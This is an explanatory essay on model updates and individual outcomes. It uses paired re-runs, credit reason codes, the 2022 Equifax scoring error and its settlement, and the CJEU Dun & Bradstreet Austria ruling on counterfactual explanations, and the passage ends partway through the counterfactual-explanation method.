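# Can deployers tell individuals how a change to a trained model changed their outcome?

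## What it takes to know that a change to a model changed one person's outcome

Banks, hospitals, schools and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. An organisation that uses an AI system this way is a deployer, and one that builds and supplies the model is a provider. Both terms follow the European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the definitions in the European Union's AI Act. A bank that builds its own credit model is both a deployer and a provider.

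Models usually change after their main training ends. A post-training intervention is a change that someone makes to a model or its outputs after that point. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, as when a lender trains last year's credit model on this year's defaults. Changing the reward alters the signal that a model learns to maximise. For example, the provider of a benefits-advice chatbot might start to reward short answers, and the chatbot might then stop mentioning exceptions. Post-processing applies a rule to the outputs without changing the model, as when a university raises the predicted mark it requires from 60 to 65. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) describes more complex versions that set a separate cut-off for each group, or that reverse the predictions in which the model has little confidence.

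A person affected by a model's decision can ask why the system made it, or how a change to the model affected it. The first question is more familiar. A reason code answers it with a short standard statement of a factor that counted against a credit applicant. A counterfactual explanation answers it by stating how the person's data would have had to differ for the same model to decide otherwise. A refused borrower can't learn from either whether the bank would have refused them before it changed the model. The old model might have approved an applicant whose reason code is now low income, even with the same income.

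Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, distinguishes inference opacity from update opacity. Inference opacity is the inability of experts to tell why a model produces a certain output from a certain input. Update opacity is their inability to tell why the current version produces a different output from the same input than an earlier version did. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters a patient's findings into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters identical findings for a second patient and gets a different diagnosis. Even a good explanation of the second diagnosis covers only the current version. Hatherley concludes that the usual explanation methods, including counterfactual explanations, do not reduce update opacity.

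Hatherley mostly asks why two versions of a model disagree. Before answering that, a deployer needs to know whether the versions disagreed about this person at all, which is often easier to find out.

### The individual effect and the paired re-run

Let the old system be the whole decision procedure before the intervention, and the new system the whole procedure after it. For a person with record $x$, the individual effect of the change is

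$$\text{new}(x) - \text{old}(x),$$

the new system's decision on that record minus the old system's decision on the same record. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the effect is +1 for a person who gains an approval through the change, −1 for a person who loses one, and 0 for everybody else. A case where the two systems give different results, in either direction, is a flip. The word carries no verdict on which system was right; a newer version can be wrong where the older one was not.

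The definition copies a standard one from statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the causal effect of a treatment on one unit (a pupil, a household, a plot of land) as the unit's response under the treatment minus its response under the alternative. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the standard one, so nobody can observe the new programme's effect on that child. With a light switch, most people would accept that they have seen both outcomes after turning the light on and then off. Holland traced this confidence to two assumptions: the response does not depend on when one tries each option (temporal stability), and trying one option does not alter the later response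 to the other (causal transience).

Running decision software on a person's record does not change the record, so a program run today on a copy of last March's record can return what it returned last March. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) define the individual effect of a change in a machine-learning model's training settings as the difference between two models' outputs on one input. They distinguish this from a counterfactual explanation, which compares one model's outputs on two inputs. They note that a computer can in principle produce both models' outputs, because every step is deterministic when the random seed is fixed. They could not do this in every case because each alternative model needs its own training run, which would have taken too much computation. A deployer that kept the old version already has both models.

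All of this recovers only the decision, not what would have happened afterward. We cannot know whether the refused applicant would have repaid the loan or bought the house, any more than we can know how the pupil's year would have gone otherwise.

The old and new models must be run on the same record, because people change too. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) starts with a credit score that rises over a year, which could be because the lender installed a new model or because the customer got richer. Suppose the old model gave a customer 600 last year and the new model gives her 650 this year. If the old model gives 670 on this year's record, the update lowered her score by 20 points, and her score rose only because her improved finances added 70.

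Budhathoki and colleagues divide such a change between model and data by averaging the new model's effect on last year's record and its effect on this year's. If the new model would have given her 590 last year, the update's share is the average of −10 and −20, or −15. The method is sensible, but it addresses a slightly different question from hers, and it can mislead. They construct a case in which the two effects cancel exactly, so the average is zero although the new model changed the output both times. When a person disputes a decision, the deployer should measure the new model's effect on the record used for that decision.

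The procedure is a paired re-run, in which the deployer runs the old and new systems on the stored record and compares the results. One of the two decisions is normally on file already, so the deployer can check that the version that made it produces the same decision again. If it does not, something other than the model has changed, and the comparison is of little use until someone finds out what.

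Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, compared two parsers, programs that read reports and extract a number and a status flag. Their workflow had replaced one parser with the other, and they ran both on all 312 stored research records. Each parser first reproduced its own archived output for every record. The two parsers then disagreed on 11 records: six had a different number, three gained a number, one lost its number, and one kept the same number but took it from a different source. The exercise was small, it used research records rather than people, and the parsers are simple compared with a modern AI model. But it produced the kind of result a deployer would need, a list of the records that the change affected.

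### Why totals identify nobody

Most reports on a model change contain something much cruder. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the old system approves 500 of them, and the new system approves 520 of the same 1,000. The simplest reading is that 20 people gained an approval and nobody lost one:

| | New system approves | New system refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old system approves** | 500 | 0 | 500 |
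| **Old system refuses** | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| **Total** | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

The same totals also fit 120 people gaining and 100 losing:

| | New system approves | New system refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old system approves** | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **Old system refuses** | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| **Total** | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

An announcement that approvals rose from 50% to 52% is true in both cases, but in one it leaves out 100 people who lost a loan.

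Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out the range that totals alone allow. The losers cannot outnumber the 500 people whom the old system approved or the 480 whom the new system refuses, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 480 losers, and correspondingly 20 to 500 gainers. Breaking the totals down by people's characteristics narrows the range, but Kallus proves that it narrows to a single number only in special cases, chiefly when those characteristics fully determine the outcome under one of the two options. That almost never happens with the web users and job seekers Kallus has in mind, but it is normal for a deterministic decision program, because the record fixes the output. A deployer that goes back to the records can therefore find out what an experimenter cannot.

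Individuals can't learn how the change affected them from the average effect either. In the loan example, the average effect is +0.02 approvals per applicant, but no applicant experienced an effect of 0.02. Holland argues more generally that when effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully statisticians estimate it.

Lenders have long known that a new model can change outcomes in both directions. *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018), from the credit bureau Experian, describes how lenders compare an old scorecard with its replacement to see which customers the new one would swap in and which it would swap out. They use the comparison to tune their strategy, and informing customers is not part of the exercise. *Scoring Innovation Means More Consumer Home Loans*, from the American credit-scoring company FICO,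 compares two generations of FICO's own score on people who had taken out mortgages. With the switch from Score 5 to Score 9, 3.9% of them moved above a cut-off of 680 and 2.4% moved below it, a net gain of 1.5%. The total who crossed the cut-off was more than four times the net gain. The figures may differ for refused applicants, whom the sample excludes.

Sometimes a deployer can tell from the change itself whose outcomes it affected, without re-running the model. A lender that lowers its cut-off from 680 to 670 and changes nothing else knows that nobody lost an approval and that the people who gained one scored from 670 to 679. Fine-tuning offers no such guarantee. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) study updates that improve a model's overall performance but still flip particular predictions in ways that are hard to foresee.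 They link this to multiplicity, the existence of several models that perform equally well overall but decide differently about particular people. An update may replace one such model with another. Accuracy figures will not reveal this, because two models can have the same accuracy but make errors on different cases (*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, 2023).

The same limit applies to the "update card", a remedy Hatherley considers, on which developers would list a new version's performance, training data and known biases. Because the card describes the model, an applicant cannot learn from it which cell of the table she is in. She could not learn this from a completed table either, because it contains only counts. She can learn it only from the paired comparison of her own record.

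### Five conditions for a valid re-run

A paired re-run gives a trustworthy answer about one person when all of the following hold.

1. The deployer stored the person's complete input: when Liu and colleagues withheld one kind of file from their 312 records, the newer parser lost a number in six of them and the older parser's output never changed, so a gap in the record can distort the comparison.
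2. The old version still runs, which may be out of the deployer's hands, as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found when its data provider began to phase out the credit score behind its household-debt figures, a change that Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology Update*, document.
3. Chance plays no part in the result, or the deployer recorded the part it played, because sampling noise (the random draws by which a language model picks each word) can produce two different answers from one input and one model.
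4. Other people's results do not alter this person's result, as they do when applicants compete for a fixed number of places.
5. The deployer knows how the model's output became the final decision, which is hardest where staff weigh the output instead of following it; in that setting, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), even defining the model's causal effect is difficult.

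Stored inputs and a known path to the decision both depend on records kept before anyone asked for them. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises work by Cobbe, Lee and Singh, who divide an automated decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and identify the records a reviewer would later need to understand each stage. Existing records can still be false. *Record Sufficiency* also cites respondents who described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them, once record-keeping became a matter of accountability.

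A careful re-run of a model can still give the wrong outcome if it omits the last step, from output to decision. In the parser study, three of the numbers needed separate acceptance before anyone could use them. The accepted number differed from the computed one in all three cases, so even a perfect replay of the parser would have reproduced numbers that nobody adopted.

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) lists weaker standards that a scientific workflow might meet when chance makes an exact replay impossible, including statistically equivalent outcomes and a reconstruction of the evidence behind each decision. Statistical equivalence may be enough for a scientist, but it gives a refused applicant, at best, a probability that the old system would have approved her.

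### Whether, how much, and through which factor

A deployer that meets the five conditions could tell a person whether the change affected them, by how much and in which direction, and through which factor. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A deployer can tell whether the change affected someone by comparing that person's results under the old and new systems, but it has to be clear about which results it compared. Suppose a borrower's score falls from 700 to 685 under the new system, and the cut-off for approval is 680. Both systems approve her, but if the interest rate depends on the score, she may still pay more every month, and then it would be false to tell her that the change did not affect her.

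Subtracting the old system's score from the new system's gives the size and direction of the effect, here −15 points. This works only if both systems score on the same scale. If a provider replaces a score running from 300 to 850 with a probability of default, the difference between the two is meaningless, and the deployer has to compare decisions, prices or places in a ranking instead.

Identifying the factor responsible is much harder. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) propose comparing each factor's contribution to the person's score under the old and new models. To measure the contribution of a factor such as income, they replace the person's value with a typical one and see how far the score drops. They then subtract the old contribution from the new one. If income contributed 12 points under the old model and 3 under the new, the change in the weight of income accounts for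 −9 points of the change in score.

Those differences should add up to the actual change in the score, but often they don't, because factors interact and the method tests them one at a time. Hemmat and Fatemi measured the gap over 45 pairs of models trained on three small textbook datasets. The gap was zero for five pairs that differed only cosmetically. It averaged 29.6 for random forests, a common type of model that combines many decision trees, while the absolute values of the factor differences added up to 36.2 on average. With a gap that large, "your result changed because the new model gives less weight to income" is a guess. Hatherley likewise expects that any explanation comparing two versions after the fact will approximate the difference in how they work, and may persuade people more than it should.

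A factor can also change when the result does not. In the parser study, this happened to one record, which kept its number but took it from a new source. The equivalent in lending is an applicant whom the old system refuses because of her debts and the new one refuses because of her short credit history. The individual effect on the lender's decision is zero, but if she spent the year paying off her debts because of the first refusal, the change of model mattered to her a good deal.

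## Reason codes in United States credit refusals, and the Equifax scoring error of 2022

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit has to say why. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and section 1002.9 of Regulation B implements it. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the purpose was for applicants to learn, for example, that a short residence in the area or a recent change of job counted against them, rather than hear only that they did not meet the lender's standards.

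### What a refusal notice must contain

Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal policies or failed to reach a qualifying score. It must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and can either give the reasons in that notice or tell her of her right to request them.

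The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the rule, sets no number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but warns that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender can't omit a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily against her, the lender must list that on the notice. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

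Many lenders use a scorecard first and a loan officer afterward. The reasons for a refusal come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if her score fell into a grey band between approval and refusal and an officer then turned her down. A new scorecard can change who reviews an application as well as how many points it earns. An applicant who would have passed outright a month earlier, under the old scorecard, may fall into the grey band under the new one and be refused by an officer over her job history. The lender can give her accurate reasons from both stages without mentioning that her application went to an officer because the scorecard changed.

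Some people affected by a model change get no reasons. If the new scorecard puts a borrower in a more expensive price band and she accepts the offer, Regulation B doesn't treat that as a refusal.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing credit to disclose that score, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). According to the CFPB, this list does not replace the reasons for the lender's own decision. The act also covers more people than Regulation B because its notice rules apply to any person who makes such a decision, not only to creditors, as the CFPB noted in the Federal Register. An applicant refused credit both before and after a model update could compare the two scores, but the difference would reflect both the change of model and any changes in her finances.

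### How lenders choose the reasons

The commentary accepts several ways of picking the reasons. A lender can calculate the average score on each factor among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and list the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. It can instead use the averages for all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

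Suppose the pass mark is 600 and applicants near it average 200 points on each of three factors. A lender replaces its scorecard, and the same application gets the following results under the old and new versions.

| | Length of history | Card use | Income | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average near the pass mark** | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | |
| **Old scorecard** | 150 | 230 | 225 | 605 | Approved |
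| **New scorecard** | 120 | 240 | 230 | 590 | Refused |

Under the new scorecard, the applicant scores 80 points below average on length of credit history and above average on the other two factors. The lender puts "length of credit history" on the notice, which is accurate and satisfies the rule. But the old scorecard, under which the lender would have approved her, also had length of history as her weakest factor, at 50 points below average. She will probably conclude that her history is too short for this lender, although it was long enough before the update. The lender does not have to tell her about the new scorecard.

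A scorecard adds up points, so the lender can trace the change in her score exactly. She lost 30 points for length of history and gained 10 for card use and 5 for income, a net loss of 15. This leaves no unexplained remainder like the one Hemmat and Fatemi found in random forests.

In this example, it is only by chance that the notice lists the factor that lost her the loan. Suppose the new scorecard had given her 150 for length of history, 200 for card use and 235 for income, a total of 585. Length of history would still be the only factor below average, so the lender would still list it, even though it earned the same points as before. The whole drop in her score would come from card use, which fell from 230 to 200. Since 200 is the average, the lender would have no reason to list card use. The notice would be accurate, but an applicant who used it to find out what had changed would pick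 the wrong factor.

The list also depends on the comparison group. Suppose that all applicants, including the many who pass easily, average 170 points for length of history, 250 for card use and 260 for income. The applicant with 120, 240 and 230 falls short of these averages by 50, 10 and 30. Income is now her second reason for refusal, though it was above average when the lender compared her with people near the pass mark. A lender can therefore change the reasons it gives by switching comparison groups, without changing the model.

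### Reasons from machine-learning models

Machine-learning models often don't assign a fixed number of points to each factor, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. A high card balance may matter little for someone with a 20-year credit record but a great deal for someone with a one-year record. Lenders that use such models commonly use Shapley values, which give each factor's average contribution to the score. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

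The calculation starts from the average score of a reference group. The lender's software switches the factors one at a time from the group's values to the applicant's, and records how far the score moves at each switch. The size of each move depends on which factors have already switched, so the method averages over every possible order. For a model with $n$ factors, the Shapley value of factor $i$ is

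$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all factors, $S$ is any subset that leaves out factor $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average score when the factors in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the reference group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ switch before $i$.

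Suppose the reference group's average score is 640. Giving the model only the applicant's short history lowers the score to 600, giving it only her card use lowers it to 630, and giving it both lowers it to 570. Length of history lowers the score by 40 points if it is added first and by 60 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −50. Card use lowers the score by 10 or 30 points, so its value is −20. Together they account for the full 70 points between 640 and 570. The lender would list length of history first and card use second.

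A real model may have hundreds of inputs, which can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so software estimates the values from a sample or uses the model's structure to simplify the calculation. The lender then groups inputs that measure similar things, sets aside those that raised the score, and translates the groups that lowered it most into standard phrases.

The commentary doesn't mention Shapley values, so a lender that uses them is relying on the clause about substantially similar methods. The lender has a reasonable case, because on a scorecard that adds points, a factor's Shapley value equals the applicant's points minus the reference group's average, which is the measure the commentary uses. For the refused applicant in the table, the values are −80, +40 and +30. When factors interact, the two approaches can give different results, and different ways of filling in the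 missing factors can produce different rankings.

A lender could calculate Shapley values under both models and subtract, but the result needs care, because each set of values starts from its own model's average. Writing $\text{new}(x)$ and $\text{old}(x)$ for the two scores, and a bar for the reference group's average, the differences add up to

$$\sum_i \bigl(\phi_i^{\text{new}} - \phi_i^{\text{old}}\bigr) = \bigl[\text{new}(x) - \text{old}(x)\bigr] - \bigl[\overline{\text{new}} - \overline{\text{old}}\bigr].$$

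If the new model lowers both the applicant's score and the group's average by 15 points, the changes in the factors' contributions sum to zero. But she still loses the loan if her score falls from 605 to 590 and the pass mark stays at 600. The changes in contributions alone would not explain the refusal, so the lender would also have to report the change in the average.

### Swapped in and swapped out

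The swap-set comparison that Experian describes is effectively a paired re-run. Lenders usually run it on a batch of past applications before they adopt a new scorecard.

| Applicant | Old score | New score | Old decision | New decision | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 640 | 655 | Approved | Approved | No change |
| B | 605 | 590 | Approved | Refused | Swapped out |
| C | 585 | 610 | Refused | Approved | Swapped in |
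| D | 560 | 570 | Refused | Refused | No change |

Applicant B is the woman from the earlier example. The lender wants to know whether people like her repay less reliably than people like C. It has repayment records for people like B, whom it approved at the time, but it has to estimate how reliably people like C would have repaid, because it never lent to them.

An applicant's outcome depends on the cut-off as much as on the scorecard. Lenders often choose a new cut-off to keep the approval rate steady, in which case the number of applicants swapped in must equal the number swapped out, as with B and C here. If this lender had lowered the cut-off to 590 when it introduced the new scorecard, B would have kept her approval. A comparison that applied the old cut-off to both scorecards would then wrongly show her losing it.

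These lists normally cover only past applicants, not someone who applies after the launch. To tell whether the new scorecard changed her outcome, the lender has to keep running the old one alongside it. This is inexpensive for a simple scorecard, and the lender could then add a line to the refusal notice: "Under the scorecard we used until March, we would have approved this application." Regulation B does not require such a line, and lenders have reason to omit it because it invites complaints.

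### The law at the end of 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars on what lenders that use complex algorithms must tell the applicants they refuse. In circular 2022-03, it took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even when their model is too opaque to explain. In circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) repeated that the reasons must accurately describe the factors behind the decision, and warned lenders not to tick the closest item on a sample form when the real reason was something else. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

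Regulation B and its commentary remain in force, and the commentary contains the accuracy requirement on which the 2023 circular relied. A lender with an opaque model therefore owes the same notice as before. The agency has withdrawn its explicit statement that opacity is no excuse, which may matter for enforcement. The withdrawal made no difference to an applicant asking about a change of model, because the circulars dealt with the reasons for a decision, not with what an earlier model would have decided.

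Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lenders it covers will have to tell refused customers in plain language what part the automated system played in the decision. Customers will also be able to correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review. Regulation B gives them no right to such a review. But the Colorado law does not require lenders to tell customers that the model has changed, or what the previous version would have decided. A customer could ask about this during a human review, but the reviewer could reconsider the application without running the old model.

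### The Equifax coding error

Equifax is one of the three nationwide credit bureaus in the United States, which keep files on people's borrowing and sell reports and scores to lenders. In 2022 it accidentally changed a large number of scores, then worked out which ones. Equifax was the provider and the lenders were the deployers. The fault was in the data that Equifax's software fed to existing models, such as FICO's. Nobody had retrained a model, but the effect on a borrower was the same as if someone had altered the model.

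According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server on 17 March 2022 and put "test code" into a live system. Certain scoring models that relied on dates began to count from a fixed date instead of the current one. This led to errors in the models' inputs, known as attributes, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Equifax also sold some of the miscalculated attributes to companies that used them to build their own scores, so the error could affect those scores too.

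A wrong date on the server could make a borrower's credit history look shorter than it was. If a borrower opened her first account in January 2012 and applied for a loan in April 2022, her history was 123 months long. A server counting to January 2021 (a date chosen only for illustration) would have made it 108 months. A lender that refused her might have listed "length of credit history" as the reason. The lender would have actually scored that factor and had no duty to explain how it counted, so neither she nor the lender would have noticed the error.

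Her credit report wouldn't have helped either. In its first public statement, on 2 August, Equifax (2022) offered the reassurance that the error had not changed the information in credit reports. A consumer who followed the usual advice to order her report and look for mistakes would therefore have found no sign of the error. Checking her score again after the fix wouldn't have revealed it either, because the score was correct by then.

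Equifax began investigating the error on 22 March 2022, partly fixed it on 6 April and finished fixing it on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement between the state and the company. In August 2022, Equifax had said that the error ended on 6 April.

### Recomputing the scores

Later in 2022, Equifax compared the scores and attributes it had sent during those three weeks with simulated versions that corrected for the error. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), which Equifax signed with the consumers Sarah Hunter, Maurice Moore and Michael Rodela, calls this comparison the OMS Analysis, after the server's initials. This nationwide paired re-run gave Equifax a list of the people whose scores had changed.

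The number of people on such a list depends largely on what counts as a change. Equifax told the public that fewer than 300,000 consumers had a score shift of 25 points or more. The CFPB, citing Equifax's own analysis, said that scores fell by at least 25 points for 139,000 people and were at least 10 points too low for more than 600,000. The two 25-point figures are compatible if Equifax was counting rises as well as falls. The lawsuit that led to the settlement covers everyone whose score or attributes differed at all, if Equifax reported them to a third party. That is about four million people, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a law firm's summary.

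| Consumers with | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A fall of 25 points or more | 139,000 | CFPB |
| A shift of 25 points or more | Fewer than 300,000 | Equifax |
| A fall of 10 points or more | More than 600,000 | CFPB |
| Any difference in a reported score or attribute | About 4 million | Orrick |

Equifax chose a true figure from near the bottom of this range and also said that most scores had not shifted. *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans* (Singhal, 2022) quotes the statement as "the vast majority" of scores, while the version on Equifax's website has only "the majority". Early reports cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office suggested that the error may have affected about 12% of scores, which would be consistent with Equifax's figure and both versions of its statement.

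Equifax's list of affected people was incomplete at first. Equifax estimated that the error lowered the scores of about 51,000 people seeking credit in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania Attorney General noted that this left out an unknown number of "soft" inquiries, which do not appear on a consumer's report. In New York, Equifax estimated about 76,000 people, and the state estimated over 77,000 with soft inquiries included, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

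### From a changed score to a changed decision

Identifying which lending decisions changed requires more than a list of changed scores. Two days after its first statement, Equifax (2022) pointed out that lenders have their own rules, which may combine scores from several bureaus with income, savings, existing debts and other factors. Its initial analysis suggested that only a small number of consumers whose scores changed might have received a different decision.

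Equifax had a commercial interest in saying so, but the general point is correct. If a borrower's score should have been 700 and Equifax sent 675, her outcome depends on where she applied.

| Lender's rule | Result with 675 | Result with 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve from 660 | Approved | Approved |
| Approve from 680 | Refused | Approved |
| Approve from 660, with a lower interest rate from 690 | Approved at the higher rate | Approved at the lower rate |
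| Approve from 680, using the middle of three bureaus' scores (the others being 690 and 710) | Approved on 690 | Approved on 700 |

The same 25-point error loses her the loan at one lender and makes no difference at another with the same cut-off. The lender that approves from 680 would have refused someone whose score fell from 682 to 679, but that person would not appear in Equifax's count of large shifts or in the CFPB's count of falls of 10 points or more. The size of the shift is a poor guide to who was harmed, particularly for people near a cut-off.

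Someone had to apply the lender's rule to the corrected score to find out which decisions had changed. Equifax had the score, but the lender had the rule and the rest of the application. Equifax sent lenders updated scores for the affected weeks, and sent updated data to lenders that calculated their own scores. Its chief executive, Mark Begor, told an investor conference in June that the company had been working with customers, meaning the businesses that buy its data, for five or six weeks on the possible effects.

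In the summer of 2022, according to the New York Attorney General's announcement (Hudson Valley Press, *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*), Equifax notified the lenders and insurers whose customers the error might have harmed. Equifax offered to reimburse them if they gave those customers the interest rates or premiums that correct data would have produced. Dozens of lenders and insurers did so. For those customers, at least, a deployer must have established that the error had changed the price.

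The arrangement did less for refused applicants than for borrowers who paid too much, because a refused applicant has no interest rate to adjust. It also relied on lenders to act first. The Pennsylvania Attorney General secured a promise that Equifax would honour reimbursement requests from lenders until the end of 2024, but Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for only 25 months. For decisions from the spring of 2022, that period ended around mid-2024. After that, a lender might no longer have had the records to check a refusal.

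Equifax did not write to the affected consumers in 2022. It advised people who had applied for credit in those weeks and thought the error might have affected the decision to ask the lender, but few had any grounds for thinking so. Senator Warren's office (2022) reported that on 5 August a group of lawmakers demanded to know why the company had failed to notify these consumers.

The regulators didn't produce a list of changed decisions either. The CFPB found that Equifax had failed to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and had engaged in an unfair practice. It said only that thousands of consumers "may have been offered less favorable credit terms". Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The New York Attorney General stated more firmly that the error had led lenders and insurers to charge some people more. Equifax paid New York $725,000, and the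 state undertook to directly contact dozens of consumers who had bought an Equifax product that showed them a wrong score. Pennsylvania received $485,000, all of it for civil penalties and the cost of the investigation. Its agreement requires Equifax to review and test code more carefully before using it, but not to inform the estimated 51,000 residents affected.

### The $100 million settlement

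Individual notices came only with the class action. A federal judge in Georgia gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement on 17 August 2026, and ConsumerAffairs reports that the final hearing is due on 22 January 2027. Equifax denies breaking the law.

The agreement identifies claimants from the re-run. The class consists of people in the United States about whom Equifax reported a score or attribute that differed, "according to the OMS Analysis", from what it would have been without the error. Equifax had 28 days from preliminary approval to give the settlement administrator a list of these people with their latest addresses. The administrator then had until late September to send the first emails, with letters for people it could not reach by email. Each notice includes a claim number and a PIN. A consumer doesn't need to find an old refusal letter or prove that she applied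 for anything. But the definition leaves out anyone Equifax's analysis missed, even if the error changed her score.

The recipient learns that Equifax reported information about her that "was affected by a coding issue on one of Equifax's servers". The standard wording omits her two scores, the size and direction of the difference, the name of the lender and the result of the application. The class covers any difference, so her score may have been too high, and she may have got a loan because of the error.

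Everyone who files a valid claim receives an equal share, so a person whose score was off by two points will get the same amount as one who lost a mortgage. The consumers' lawyers estimate payments of about $95 to $280 each. They plan to ask for up to a third of the fund in fees, plus up to $500,000 in expenses, so those payments imply at most 240,000 to 700,000 claims from a class of about four million. Dividing the money according to harm would have required knowing the rule each lender applied to each application. The lawyers had obtained documents and data from numerous third parties during almost four years of litigation, but the settlement is still based only on changes in scores.

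To claim a payment, a consumer signs a form that includes the sentence "I believe that I was harmed and wish to recover." The notice gives her no basis for that belief. If she thinks the error cost her much more than the payment, she can opt out and sue Equifax herself. She would then need to find out which lender received the wrong score and what that lender would have done with the right one.

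## The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment and counterfactual explanations

In the European Union, a person's main right to an explanation of an automated decision comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This article lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation has made a significant decision about them by automated means alone, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Academics argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that it did.

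### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator (the deployer) relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B, the provider). The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment to CK. D&B went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. By then, D&B had told CK only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

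CK won her case but still did not get an explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already told her enough, although D&B had told her nothing more since the ruling. CK challenged the council's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what D&B owed her. The expert's answer included the data D&B had used, the formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have earned the same value. So that she could check all this, D&B would also have to list the scores it had calculated "using the same calculation rule" in the six months before and after hers, which would exclude scores from any other version of the formula.

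The information D&B gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator relied on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month, so she had good reason to want a check. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much D&B had to disclose.

The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

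The words "actually applied" are a problem for anyone asking about a change of model. If D&B had replaced its model a month before it scored CK, the old model would have played no part in her score, and D&B could have explained the score fully without mentioning the old model.

The Court came closer to a comparison when it said that the right covers an explanation of the difference between CK's two results, the good one D&B reported to her and the bad one the operator used. If a company scored someone with an old model in March and a new one in June, she could cite this passage, since she also has two conflicting results. But the Court went on to require only an account of how D&B reached the result the operator used. It did not suggest that a company must run a retired model to find out how it would have scored someone.

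The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation for D&B to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term.

### Searching for the nearest approved record

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to compute such explanations. Software searches for the record closest to the person's own that would get the other decision:

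$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $f_w$ is the model with its weights $w$, $x$ is the person's real record, $x'$ is the altered record, and $y'$ is the output she wants. The first term penalises an altered record whose output is far from $y'$, and the second penalises one that is far from $x$. The software finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to $y'$. Searches from several random starting points can give several explanations for the same refusal.

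For the distance $d$, they suggest adding up the changes to all the factors, after dividing each by how much that factor typically varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

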